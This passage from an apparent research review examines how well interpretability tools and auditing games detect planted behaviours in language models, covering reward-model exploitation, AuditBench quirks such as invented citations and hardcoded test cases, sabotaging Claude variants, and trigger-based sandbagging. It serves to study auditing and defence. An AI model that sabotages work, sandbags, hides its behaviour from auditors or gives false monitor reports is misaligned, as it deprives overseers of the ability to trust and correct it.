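A field counts as relevant if changing it alone changes the answer more than 1% of the time, so trees that reduce to one field don't distort this score. In one case, the true rule used color, horsepower and drivetrain, and the agent's rule was "yes" for white cars with front-wheel drive. The agent's rule used two of the three relevant fields and no others, so its precision was 1, its recall 2/3 and its F1 0.8. The rule correctly predicted 75% of the held-out answers.

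A rule can predict most of a model's answers and still be wrong. Wang and colleagues ran the same agent five times on a model whose rule uses fuel economy, interior and horsepower, and got five different rules. The most accurate one predicted 87% of the answers, but it included price, which is irrelevant, and left out horsepower. Anyone who accepted rules with accuracy above 85% would have confirmed this false rule. Another rule used only fuel economy, which is part of the model's rule, and predicted 57% of the answers.

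### The elicitation confounder

White-box tools read or change a model's internals, while black-box tools use only its inputs and outputs. To show that a white-box tool is useful, researchers often have an agent use it to uncover a planted behaviour. But if the agent could have found the behaviour by asking the model, its success is weak evidence that internal access is useful. Zhong and colleagues call this problem the elicitation confounder, and controlled for it by varying whether the explanations were true, missing or false.

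They also prove a limit on what a tool can add. Let $D$ be the labelled examples, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's answer to it. If $A_0$ is the best accuracy on new inputs that any predictor could achieve from the examples and the explanation, and $A_W$ is the best it could achieve with the tool's output as well, then

$$A_0 \le A_W \le A_0 + \sqrt{\frac{I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}{2}}$$

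The quantity $I$ is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the tool's output reveals about the answer to someone who already has the examples, the explanation and the new input. The best possible accuracy stays the same if $I$ is zero and can rise by at most 10 percentage points if $I$ is 0.02 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

The bound applies to ideal predictors, and GPT-5.1 isn't one. A real agent might do better with a tool that only repeats what the examples already imply, because the output draws the agent's attention to something it had missed. A gain in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the tool found new information.

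### Results by tool and explanation

Zhong and colleagues compared 18 agents. The main white-box tools were:

- Gradient attribution measures how strongly the model's preference for "yes" over "no" responds to a small change in each input token. Adding up the results for a field's tokens gives a score for the field.
- Relevance patching (RelP) does the same with a modified gradient, whose rules are meant to divide responsibility for the output more accurately among the inputs.
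- The logit lens, which turns internal values into token predictions, here gives a list of likely tokens for each layer.
- Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) supply automatically labelled features of the internal state. The agent sees the features with the largest gradient-based scores.
- Circuit tracing replaces the MLPs with sparse approximations and draws a graph of how their features influence each other and the answer.

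One black-box agent used the model's own explanation instead. Zhong and colleagues got this explanation by starting the model's reply with its answer and the word "because", then having the model generate ten more tokens. For comparison, they also wrote a program that generates random decision trees, keeps those that fit all ten examples and takes their majority vote. In the table, "none", "true" and "false" refer to the explanations the models were trained to give, and all values are percentages.

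| Added to the ten examples | Accuracy: none | Accuracy: true | Accuracy: false | F1: none | F1: true | F1: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 | 75.7 | 75.6 |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 | 71.4 | 73.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 62.1 | 60.4 | 65.1 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 | 58.2 | 64.7 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 | 57.0 | 65.6 |
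| Model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 | 80.5 | 56.2 |
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 | 60.1 | 64.2 |
| Tree search (no language model) | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 68.0 | 66.6 | 70.7 |

When explanations were missing or false, the two gradient methods raised accuracy by about 3 to 5 points over the examples alone. With three examples instead of ten, RelP raised it by about 10 points. The logit lens and SAE features made almost no difference. Zhong and colleagues describe all the other white-box tools as staying within about one point of the baseline, but circuit tracing lowered accuracy by 1.7 points when explanations were missing and 2.3 points when they were false.

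The second group shows the elicitation confounder. RelP beat the examples alone by 6.4 points there, but reading the model's explanations gave another 2.4 points, so RelP's gain doesn't count as a success for internal access. Even true explanations led to only 81.8% accuracy, because ten tokens are too few to name three fields and their values, and ten explanations can't cover all 16 paths of a depth-4 tree.

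Tree search was about as accurate as gradient attribution, even though it had no access to the model's internals. It did, however, assume that the rule was a tree. In the group with false explanations, it came within 0.2 points of RelP's accuracy. Much of the accuracy gain may therefore have been available from the ten examples. The evidence that gradients add information is stronger for identifying the fields, where RelP's F1 was 5 to 10 points higher than tree search's.

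Precision bears more directly on false confirmation, because it reflects how many of the named fields were wrong. In the group without explanations, an average of 31% of the fields an agent named from the examples alone were irrelevant. RelP reduced this to about 10% and gradient attribution to 15%, while SAE features left it at 31% and circuit tracing raised it to 34%. For depth-4 rules, half of the fields named without a tool were irrelevant, compared with 19% with RelP. Finding the right fields hardly improved prediction at that depth, and no agent exceeded 61% accuracy, probably because the exact thresholds are hard to recover from ten examples.

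### Which fields are present and which ones decide

The gradient tools' output was also in a more convenient form. It gave a total for each field, with a note that fields with high totals were more likely to be in the rule, whereas the SAE agent received roughly 20 labelled features for each of 26 layers. Zhong and colleagues checked whether the other outputs contained any usable information by converting them into a score per field and analysing what made the scores vary.

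They used 80 car models and the five fields with two possible values. For the logit lens, a field's score was the model's internal preference for the field's name. For SAEs, it was the total activity of features whose labels mention the field. The first column below shows how much of the variation in scores is explained by which field a score belongs to. The other two show how much more is explained by adding the field's value, and then whether the field is in the rule.

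| Score from | Which field | Its value | In the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradient attribution | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| SAE, distinctive features | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| SAE, most active features | 10.2% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| SAE, features chosen by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The logit lens gives some fields high scores and others low ones regardless of the rule. Zhong and colleagues conclude that such tools show how the model represents the task, while gradients show what it uses to decide. For example, one model recommends a car if and only if it is used. The SAE labels for one input included "describing condition", but also "car brands and models" and "certain model year". A reader can tell from these labels that the model represents the car's condition, brand and age, but not which of them determines the recommendation.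 RelP ranked condition first, narrowly ahead of price.

This explanation doesn't fit the last row of the table, which describes the SAE method from the main results. That method's scores don't depend on which field is present or which one determines the decision. The labels of the features it selected almost never mentioned a car field, so the method may have failed because the labels were uninformative for this task.

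At classifying whether a field is in the rule, RelP had an average AUROC of 0.90 over all ten fields and gradient attribution had 0.85. The logit lens and every SAE variant had about 0.50, which is no better than chance. A better prompt would therefore probably not have made these methods work, at least with scores of this kind.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found something similar for behaviours that nobody had planted. An agent had to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Three tools that read activations, including SAEs, didn't improve its predictions. The tools' outputs nearly always described both the feature that the edit targeted and the behaviour. But one tool, which describes activations in plain language, presented the feature as a cause of the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

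### How often agents adopted the false explanation

The third group offers a chance to measure false confirmation, since each of its 240 models supplies a false hypothesis about itself. Zhong and colleagues report how often agents named the distractor's fields, together with the rate to expect if an agent's wrong guesses were spread evenly over all irrelevant fields:

| Agent | Distractor fields named | Expected by chance |
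|---|---|---|
| Model's explanation, no internal tool | 21.8% | 15.2% |
| RelP | 5.7% | 5.1% |
| SAE features | 11.3% | 11.3% |

The false explanations misled the agent that read them. It named distractor fields 6.6 points more often than chance, and its F1 was 8 points lower than with the examples alone. Its accuracy fell by only 1.9 points, perhaps because the ten labelled answers often contradicted the false explanations. Zhong and colleagues don't say how often the agent named distractor fields when it had only the examples, but they report no significant bias towards those fields for any agent except the one that read the explanations.

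The low rates for RelP and SAE features suggest that neither tool wrongly identified the distractor fields as the deciding ones. That error could have occurred because a model in this group also has to process the distractor fields to write its reasons. The rates don't show that internal tools protect an agent from a false explanation, because the agents using these tools were never given one.

Zhong and colleagues also had Claude Code spend about 25 hours improving an interpretability agent, and the best of its 78 versions used both RelP and the model's explanations. On the models with false explanations, it reached 79.5% accuracy and an F1 of 77.5%, slightly better than RelP alone. The explanations apparently did little harm once the agent could compare them with RelP's scores. However, this version could also start the model's explanation with the highest-scoring field, which may have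 kept the model from giving its usual false reason.

These figures count fields rather than accepted rules, so none of them is a false confirmation rate. An agent might include one distractor field in an otherwise correct rule, or adopt the whole false explanation. Zhong and colleagues published every agent's rule as text, so the false confirmation rate should be easy to obtain by deciding how much of the distractor rule counts as accepting it, then counting the agents that did.

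### Untuned tools and convenient fields

The SAEs and the sparse approximations for circuit tracing come from Gemma Scope, a public collection made for the original Gemma models. Zhong and colleagues didn't adapt them to the fine-tuned copies, both because of the cost and because training them on the task could have given the agents using them extra information about it. The poor results therefore apply to off-the-shelf tools, and adapted ones might do better.

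Zhong and colleagues mixed general text or chat data into the fine-tuning, but this didn't reduce the mismatch. The added data may not have kept the copies close to the original, though. Wang and colleagues tested one such model for each data source and depth, using a language-model judge that would be right 50% of the time by guessing. The judge could distinguish these models' written reasoning from the original Gemma's 96–99% of the time, compared with about 77% for the ordinary copies without explanations. Those ordinary copies had also become worse at conversation, especially the ones with deeper rules.

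Wang and colleagues then retrained the 80 copies on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which preserved more of the original model's abilities. The logit lens tended to improve most at recovering the rules of the copies that improved most in general knowledge and conversation. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that damage from fine-tuning may explain part of the logit lens's failure.

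The success of the gradient methods also depends on each field in Pando having its own few tokens, whose scores can be added up to give a score for the field. If a model's decision depended instead on the tone of a message or on something the text only implies, there would be no particular tokens whose scores could be added up. Zhong and colleagues accept that the gains may be hard to reproduce in real audits, though they expect tools that fail in this simple setting to fail in harder ones too.

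## Auditing games with planted behaviours

In an auditing game, a red team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and auditors, sometimes called the blue team, investigate the model without knowing how it was trained. The organisers then compare the auditors' conclusions with the truth. Pando's agents knew they were looking for a rule about ten fields, but auditors in these games have to describe, in their own words, a behaviour that could be anything a language model might do. The auditors may be people or language-model agents. Karvonen and colleagues describe a common variant in which researchers measure how much better an agent does with a particular tool than without it.

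Auditors can attribute a behaviour to a model that doesn't have it, or notice a real behaviour and explain it wrongly. Measuring how often they falsely report a planted behaviour requires clean models, which have no planted behaviour, but some of the best-known games don't include any.

### A hidden objective and four teams

The game in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a planted objective, which was to exploit errors in reward models. Reward models imitate human judges by scoring a chatbot's responses during training. The red team invented 52 errors, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. It trained Haiku on documents claiming that reward models make these errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

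The resulting model also exploited errors outside those 47. Anthropic argues that the 52 behaviours are connected only by the model's belief that reward models score them highly, so the model must be pursuing a high score. This is good evidence about the model's objective, but all of it comes from behaviour. The red team didn't choose a circuit, so the known answer covers why the model puts chocolate in an omelette but not how its layers produce that recipe.

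Four teams investigated the model with varying levels of access, and three of them also received a representative sample of its training data. After an open-ended investigation, each team learned about one of the 52 behaviours and had to identify that behaviour's root cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. A correct answer had to attribute the behaviour to errors in reward models and identify the 52 errors. Only the three teams with training data succeeded.

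The decisive step was finding the small part of the training data that describes the errors. A team could then read the list of errors or ask the model for it. Anthropic points out that a real model's training data may contain no such documents, and advises against drawing strong conclusions from the results of four teams.

The best team needed only one researcher and 90 minutes. It gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, searched the active features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and found one that responds to text about reward-model errors. This feature led the team to the relevant training data. A plain semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query, found the same data from the same sentence. The sentence and the documents both discuss unintended behaviour in AI systems, so the SAE's success didn't require access to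 knowledge the model was concealing, although it first seemed to.

The SAE did better when the researchers started from the odd behaviour. Searching the training data for a chocolate omelette recipe found only other recipes, but when the model wrote such a recipe, the active features included some about reward-model errors. Switching these features on and off affected whether the model added chocolate. This was the most direct evidence about the model's internals, but the game had no answer key to check it against. Anthropic concludes that the work doesn't establish whether interpretability helps audits in practice.

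Later in 2025, Anthropic had a language-model agent play the same game with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. A single agent won 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on early hypotheses, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had an outer loop combine their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. Ten independent runs with a 13% success rate would include at least one correct answer about 75% of the time. If the outer loop combined that many, it must often have chosen a wrong answer when at least one run had found the right one.

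The researchers also used this game to develop the agent, so the 42% may be too optimistic. A losing run may have ended in a wrong explanation, an incomplete one or none at all, so the 42% does not imply a false confirmation rate of 58%.

### AuditBench

A test on one model can't show which tools work in general, so in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 different planted behaviours. One model invents citations when asked for sources on AI safety, and another gives only positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers. A third becomes more and more defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects.

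Each behaviour was planted in Llama 3.3 70B in two ways. Transcript training used 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Document training used 40,000 texts about fictional evaluations in which researchers observe the behaviour. Each version was then trained not to confess, using two methods separately, which gives four models per behaviour.

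The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target model and usually had one additional tool. After generating 25,000 tokens, it had to reduce its findings to at most ten guesses. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then judged whether any of them captured the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 tool settings, or 896 times per setting. These are some of the results:

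| Available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and batch text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and batch user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and batch prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box tools. Text completion has the target model continue raw text outside the chat format, user sampling has it write the user's side of a conversation, and prefilling supplies the first words of its reply. In the batch versions, another model writes up to 100 varied inputs and runs them all. Without the other model's help, the same three techniques did no better than chat alone. Petri is an automated agent that holds many test conversations with a model and summarises them. Honesty steering is a white-box tool that adds a direction associated with honesty to the target's activations and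 shows the auditing agent both the normal and the altered response.

Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. The average success rate across tools ranged from 51.3% on the easiest of the four groups to 22.2% on the hardest. In the hardest group, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

White-box tools sometimes helped a lot. One of the easier models is sceptical of AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific laws. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with SAE features. But it succeeded in 15 runs with batch prefilling and 15 with batch text completion, so the elicitation confounder from Pando applies here too.

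### From a tool's output to a conclusion

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. In one test, a judge that knew the planted behaviour decided whether a tool's output would point an auditor towards it. Tools that did well in these tests often failed to help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

One problem is that agents don't use their tools enough. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. Agents also used prefilling badly, often making the target begin with words it would probably have chosen anyway.

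Tools can also distract agents. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as agents with chat alone. In half of the runs that used the summaries, the agent's questions tested ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents with chat alone almost never considered. This helped with the models that defer to users, which agents identified in 41 of 64 runs with Petri, up from 17 with chat alone. It hurt with the models that have a strong concern for animal welfare, where successes fell from 60 to 37.

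Honesty steering created more direct false leads. It often made models confess to misalignment they didn't have, and agents investigated the confessions. Liu and Chen's extra pathways and Li and Janson's "spoofing" show the same danger in circuit tests, where changing a model's internal state can produce evidence about the change instead of the model.

Finally, an agent can have the right evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion. One planted behaviour makes the target much peppier as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this escalation directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy. For a model that hardcodes test cases into its solutions to impossible programming problems, SAE features pointed to competitive programming, and agents responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. The judge in the test without an agent only had to recognise evidence for a behaviour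 it already knew, which is much easier than working out what the behaviour is.

### What the success rate leaves out

In the pep example, the agents reached a false conclusion from true evidence. The success rate counts this only as a failure to find the planted behaviour. It wouldn't count it at all if another guess on the same list had been right, because an agent that submits nine false guesses and one true one gets full credit. If every run ended with ten guesses and every successful run contained exactly one match, about 3.5% of the guesses would be correct with chat alone and 5.8% with the best tool.

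Long lists of guesses also make lucky matches more likely. If each guess had an independent 3% chance of being right, at least one of ten would be right 26% of the time. One might suspect any chatbot of some AuditBench behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) pressed a model with no planted behaviour to name its goal. Its answers partly matched the AuditBench behaviour of emotional bonding 9% of the time and that of self-promotion 6.5% of the time. One could estimate the effect of luck by running the AuditBench agent on the original Llama model and grading its ten guesses against each of the 14 behaviours.

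The agent's instructions also rule out the answer that there is no quirk. One prompt states that "there IS a specific quirk that has been intentionally inserted" and tells the agent to keep searching even if it is certain it has found the quirk. Another tells it to finish with close to the maximum number of candidates if the evidence supports them, and to keep those it is less sure about. The instructions also call for comparisons with nearby cases and honest statements of uncertainty. But the scoring ignores stated confidence, so an agent gains nothing by dropping a weak guess unless it has more than ten candidates.

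Every target has a planted behaviour, so the prompt is truthful. But with no clean models, the benchmark cannot measure how often the agent would report a behaviour in a model that has none planted. False leads lower the score only when they displace the right answer. Honesty steering apparently caused this often, since it lowered the agent's score by 13.2 percentage points. A tool that added a false guess to every list without displacing the right answer would appear harmless.

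Some of the unmatched guesses may be true, so counting them all as false wouldn't solve the problem. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove the original model's own quirks. In an early version of the benchmark, an error in the training data also made many targets write a made-up user message after their reply. An automated check found this in 20.3% of the transcripts it sampled. An agent that correctly reported this behaviour would still have been wrong according to the answer key. The researchers corrected the data and repeated the experiments. The same kind of check flagged other unintended behaviours, but these appeared in less than 1% of about 17,000 new responses, so at least some of them were probably false alarms.

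The answer key may be less reliable for the smaller models, based on Qwen3-14B, that Sheshadri and colleagues released alongside the 56. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used seven of these in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, after filtering the models by how clearly they showed the planted behaviour compared with the original Qwen.

### Comparing planted models with clean ones

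Kane and colleagues also show why a successful elicitation needs a clean model for comparison. They trained five models to misbehave only when the prompt says that nobody will review the response. For example, one ignores flaws in the user's reasoning, and another leaves out obvious risks. They also trained a control without the behaviour for each model. They tried ten common attacks on all ten models. The attacks either supplied the start of the reply or had the model speak as a character other than the assistant. A judge decided whether a neutral auditor would conclude that the model had the hidden behaviour.

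The judge gave a positive verdict about as often for the controls as for the models with planted behaviours, so a positive result from these attacks is almost no evidence of a hidden behaviour. Without the controls, some of the responses from the models with planted behaviours would have seemed to confirm a hidden behaviour.

Kane and colleagues' own method trains a small part of a model's parameters on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour and measures how readily the model picks it up. When they trained 5% of the parameters, every planted model showed its behaviour more strongly than its control did. In another test, without controls, they trained each planted model on all five behaviours. Four of the five recovered nearly all of their own behaviour but not the others. The exception was a model that leaves tasks unfinished, a behaviour that all five models learned poorly. Kane and colleagues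 have not tested the method in a realistic audit. Calculating a false alarm rate would also require a rule for how large a difference counts as a detection.

### Three saboteurs and two benign models

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested its own audit procedure in January 2026 on five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, all with internal knowledge of the company. Three of them sabotaged Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and made no special effort to evade an audit. The other two were benign. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human auditor had two hours to study the results.

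The auditor classified all five models correctly, with more than 97% confidence that each of the three saboteurs was trying to sabotage the company and less than 50% for each benign model. The benign models also raised some red flags, and one of them, acting as a monitor, gave a clearly false and misleading report. If any unexplained red flag counted as an alarm, this audit would have had at least one false alarm.

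Petri's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always identified the sabotage, but this evidence was lost when Petri combined thousands of transcripts, many of which showed other odd behaviour. The human auditor found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Treutlein and colleagues note that Petri would have succeeded alone if the benign models had behaved as well as the released Sonnet 4.5. But both benign models scored significantly worse than the released model, so an auditor who used it as the standard might have flagged them too.

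Two clean models reveal very little about the false alarm rate. If the true rate is $p$ and the models are independent, the chance that neither causes a false alarm is $(1-p)^2$. This is 5% when $p$ is 78%. Zero false alarms in two models is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with an audit that flags more than three quarters of all clean models. For $n$ clean models without a false alarm, the upper limit is

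$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Clean models, none of them flagged | Highest compatible false alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Even the 78% depends on treating the two models as a random sample of the clean models an auditor might encounter, although one was a further-trained version of the other. The detection rate is also uncertain, because three successes out of three are compatible with a true rate as low as 37%. The audit separated the two groups better than these limits suggest, but a random ranking of the five models would still put the three saboteurs on top one time in ten.

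### The sandbagging games

A model sandbags when it hides its abilities during a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes games that the UK government's AI Security Institute ran with FAR.AI to test ways of detecting sandbagging. Each game had three benign models and two sandbagging models, which underperformed unless the prompt contained a particular trigger. The auditors estimated how likely each model was to be sandbagging.

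*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* contrasts its games, in which teams had to weigh the evidence for a hypothesis fixed in advance, with Anthropic's hidden-objective game, in which teams had to choose a hypothesis from an open-ended range. Fixing the hypothesis makes errors much easier to count, because "this model is sandbagging" is false for every benign model.

After a trial game with simple models, the researchers ran a harder final game with five models in two phases. In the first phase, the auditors could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers used to look for signs of deception in a model's activations. In the second, they could also train the models.

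| | Benign models flagged | Sandbagging models found |
|---|---|---|
| Trial game | 0 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
| Final game, first phase | 3 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
| Final game, second phase | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 |

In the first phase, the auditors were more than 90% confident that each benign model was sandbagging. They wrote that only Cedar was fit for deployment, but Cedar was a sandbagger. Their stated confidence was probably exaggerated, because to win they had to give every sandbagger at least 90% and every benign model at most 50%. The red team had also given two of the benign models strange habits to attract suspicion, so an ordinary set of benign models would probably have caused fewer false alarms.

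But one benign model, Yew, had no such habit. It was a copy of the auditors' trusted reference model, a small Llama, padded with extra layers that did nothing. The auditors found its behaviour suspicious, for instance when it repeated commands that had already failed. Because it was larger, they expected it to be more capable than the reference, and they took its ordinary mistakes as a sign that it was holding back.

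Another benign model, Baobab, often used double negatives. A language-model agent that read its transcripts reported strong evidence of sandbagging on a set of difficult science questions. Baobab got 49.9% of these right, compared with 30% for the reference model. The agent suggested that Baobab had aimed for almost exactly 50% to avoid suspicion, but it could have given a similar explanation for nearly any score.

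The auditors relied most on attempts to bring out hidden ability. In the first phase they looked for prompts that raised a model's scores, but benign models often improved as much as the sandbagging ones, sometimes with prompts unrelated to the task. In the second phase they trained models on a single correct solution to a task and checked whether their scores rose. This worked on both sandbagging models, although the auditors ran out of time to try it on Yew or on the one task where Oak, the second sandbagger, was underperforming.

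The same training raised Baobab's score on the science questions by 10 percentage points, and the trusted reference model's score on a set of reasoning tasks by the same amount. The game's rules defined a sandbagger as a model that scores at least 10 points higher with its trigger, so 10 points would be a natural threshold for this test, but it would have produced false alarms. On tic-tac-toe, most models improved to nearly 100%, but the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the example. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* concludes that such training removes sandbagging more reliably than it detects it.

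Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate error rates. The final game also used the same models in both phases, so the six cases behind its five false alarms are not independent.

### Right answers with doubtful explanations

Taylor and Bloom acknowledge that the planted sandbagging may not differ much from ordinary underperformance, since almost any model does better with some prompts than with others. When Baobab improved after training, it may have had an ability that the test had missed. If so, the auditors were right that it could do better and wrong only about why. Even in Oak, a real sandbagger, much of the improvement probably had nothing to do with the planted behaviour, because training on one example raised its score by about 35 points and the planted trigger raised it by only 13.

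These games don't grade claims about what happens inside a model. An AuditBench agent succeeds by describing what the target does, so it could give a completely false account of the responsible neurons without losing marks. An agent that used SAE features to find a behaviour may have learned the right topic from them without learning how the model produces its answers. Counting false claims about mechanism would require a testbed more like InterpBench.

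The deception probe in the sandbagging game shows that a method can flag the right model without correctly explaining its behaviour. Cedar's probe scores were clearly raised on many tasks and were lower when the researchers supplied the trigger that restored its full ability, so an auditor who trusted the probe would have correctly flagged Cedar. On tic-tac-toe, however, the probe tended to indicate more deception when Cedar played correctly than when it blundered because of its sandbagging.

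## How far error rates on planted mechanisms apply to ordinary models

Almost every error count so far comes from a model that somebody built or altered for testing. An ordinary language model performs a huge number of tasks with the same weights and probably stores many features in overlapping directions (superposition). It often has backup components too. Each testbed lacks some of this:

| Testbed | Tasks in one network | Superposition | Backup components | Size | What its makers know |
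|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr | One | None, unless compressed | None by design | Up to 2.7 million parameters | Every weight |
| InterpBench | One | Unlikely, as there are few features | Possible, though later training discourages them | A few small layers | Which component carries which variable |
| Pando | Many, from the original Gemma | Probably | Probably | 2 billion parameters | Which input fields decide the answer |
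| AuditBench | Many, from the original Llama | Probably | Probably | 70 billion parameters | The behaviour and the training data |

The more a testbed resembles an ordinary language model, the less its makers know about its mechanism. In Pando and AuditBench, training alone determined the mechanism, as it does in an ordinary model, so nobody can check a claim about what a particular attention head does. InterpBench is a compromise between these models and Tracr's.

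### Are InterpBench's models realistic?

Gupta and colleagues compared models trained using their strict method to "natural" transformers, which they trained only to get the right answers on the same tasks.

For the task of computing the fraction of "x" tokens, they first took one MLP weight matrix from each kind of model and measured how far its distribution of values was from the natural model's. The KL divergence was 6.87 for the Tracr model and 0.16 for the strictly trained one. The strictly trained model therefore lacks the most obvious oddity of compiled models, which is that most of their weights are zero. But a histogram ignores where each weight is, so shuffling a matrix's entries would destroy whatever it computes without changing its histogram.

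In the other comparison, Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC at many thresholds, mean-ablated the components it rejected and recorded the remaining accuracy. Averaged over five tasks, the correlation with the natural model's accuracies was 0.80 for strictly trained models and 0.57 for Tracr models. Some correlation is expected whatever the mechanism, because accuracy tends to fall in any model as ACDC rejects more of it.

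Models trained without the strictness loss were closest to the natural ones on both measures, with a divergence of 0.12 and a correlation of 0.86. Gupta and colleagues consider these differences too small to support a substantial claim. If they are real, the strictness loss, which keeps other components out of the computation, also makes the model slightly less natural.

For these comparisons, the researchers gave all the models the same architecture as the compiled ones, so the models lacked the extra heads that InterpBench adds outside the circuit, which are the parts a discovery method might wrongly include. A "natural" model here is only one trained in the usual way on one tiny task. The IOI model in InterpBench has a residual stream of 64 dimensions, compared with 768 in GPT-2 small, and nobody has shown that it resembles GPT-2 in other respects.

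### Several circuits in one model

In *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tried to fix the most obvious gap, that each InterpBench model does only one task. They designed circuits by hand for four tasks: checking whether brackets balance, checking whether there are more opening than closing brackets, removing consecutive duplicates, and removing every token that has already appeared. They trained a separate transformer to implement each circuit, to check that the circuit was learnable, then trained single transformers to implement several.

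A token at the start of the input identifies the task. Each circuit has its own attention heads, but the circuits share MLPs. Anders and Garriga-Alonso hoped this would produce polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things and are common in language models.

When tasks are combined, swapping in the task token from another input can leave the model with a bracket task and the letter "c", which that task doesn't define. Anders and Garriga-Alonso had the algorithm replace such tokens with random valid ones, a rule that nothing in ordinary training would lead a model to learn.

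Anders and Garriga-Alonso released the models for others to test sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on, but didn't measure any error rates themselves. They also ran out of time to check whether any neurons became polysemantic. Sharing an MLP doesn't guarantee this, since a large enough MLP could give each task its own neurons. The task token also means the model never has to run two circuits on the same input, whereas a language model may have to track grammar, facts and tone at once.

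### Traces left by narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuned language models already perform many tasks and represent many features before a behaviour is planted in them. But fine-tuning on one narrow subject can make the planted behaviour unusually easy to read from the activations.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, a study of 33 fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Most had learned false facts, for example about baking cakes. Others had learned to give bad advice, to hide a word in a guessing game or to prefer cats.

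The researchers ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text. For each of the first five token positions, they averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations across the texts. They converted these average differences into likely words, and they also added the differences to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary questions. For the cake model, the words included "culinary". With the differences added, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text about a cake-baking method.

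An agent based on GPT-5 received these activation results and could send five prompts to both models. It identified at least the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, and for 82% when it could send no prompts. An agent without the activation results did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the activation along the average difference with the original model's value. The fine-tuned models then became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of the three became better at predicting unrelated text.

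Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces. When half the data was unrelated text, no agent averaged more than 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. But the models also learned the false facts less firmly, especially a small Llama model. The kind of broad fine-tuning that turns a language model into a chatbot left little or no trace.

A white-box tool can therefore do well on a narrowly fine-tuned model by reading traces of the fine-tuning that may be absent from an ordinary model. AuditBench's results are consistent with this, because white-box tools helped more on the models trained on documents, and only the transcript training mixed in ordinary conversations. With the weaker training against confession, Sheshadri and colleagues found that the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the document-trained models but changed it by less than a percentage point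 on the transcript-trained ones. Traces can't fully explain the difference, though. Batch text completion, which doesn't use the model's internals, reached 86.6% on the same document-trained models, so training on documents also seems to make a behaviour easier to find from a model's outputs.

### Does failure on an easy model predict failure on a hard one?

Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a "worst-case analysis", by which they mean that a method that can't find the right circuit there won't give faithful results on the most advanced language models. (From the method's point of view, InterpBench is closer to the best case.) Zhong and colleagues argue similarly that a tool that struggles with Pando's simple rules is unlikely to solve real audits. The argument needs these premises:

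1. The method fails on the planted model, according to a correct answer key.
2. The failure is the method's own, and doesn't come from the way someone set it up or from a peculiarity of the planted model.
3. Ordinary models are at least as hard for this method in every respect that matters to it.

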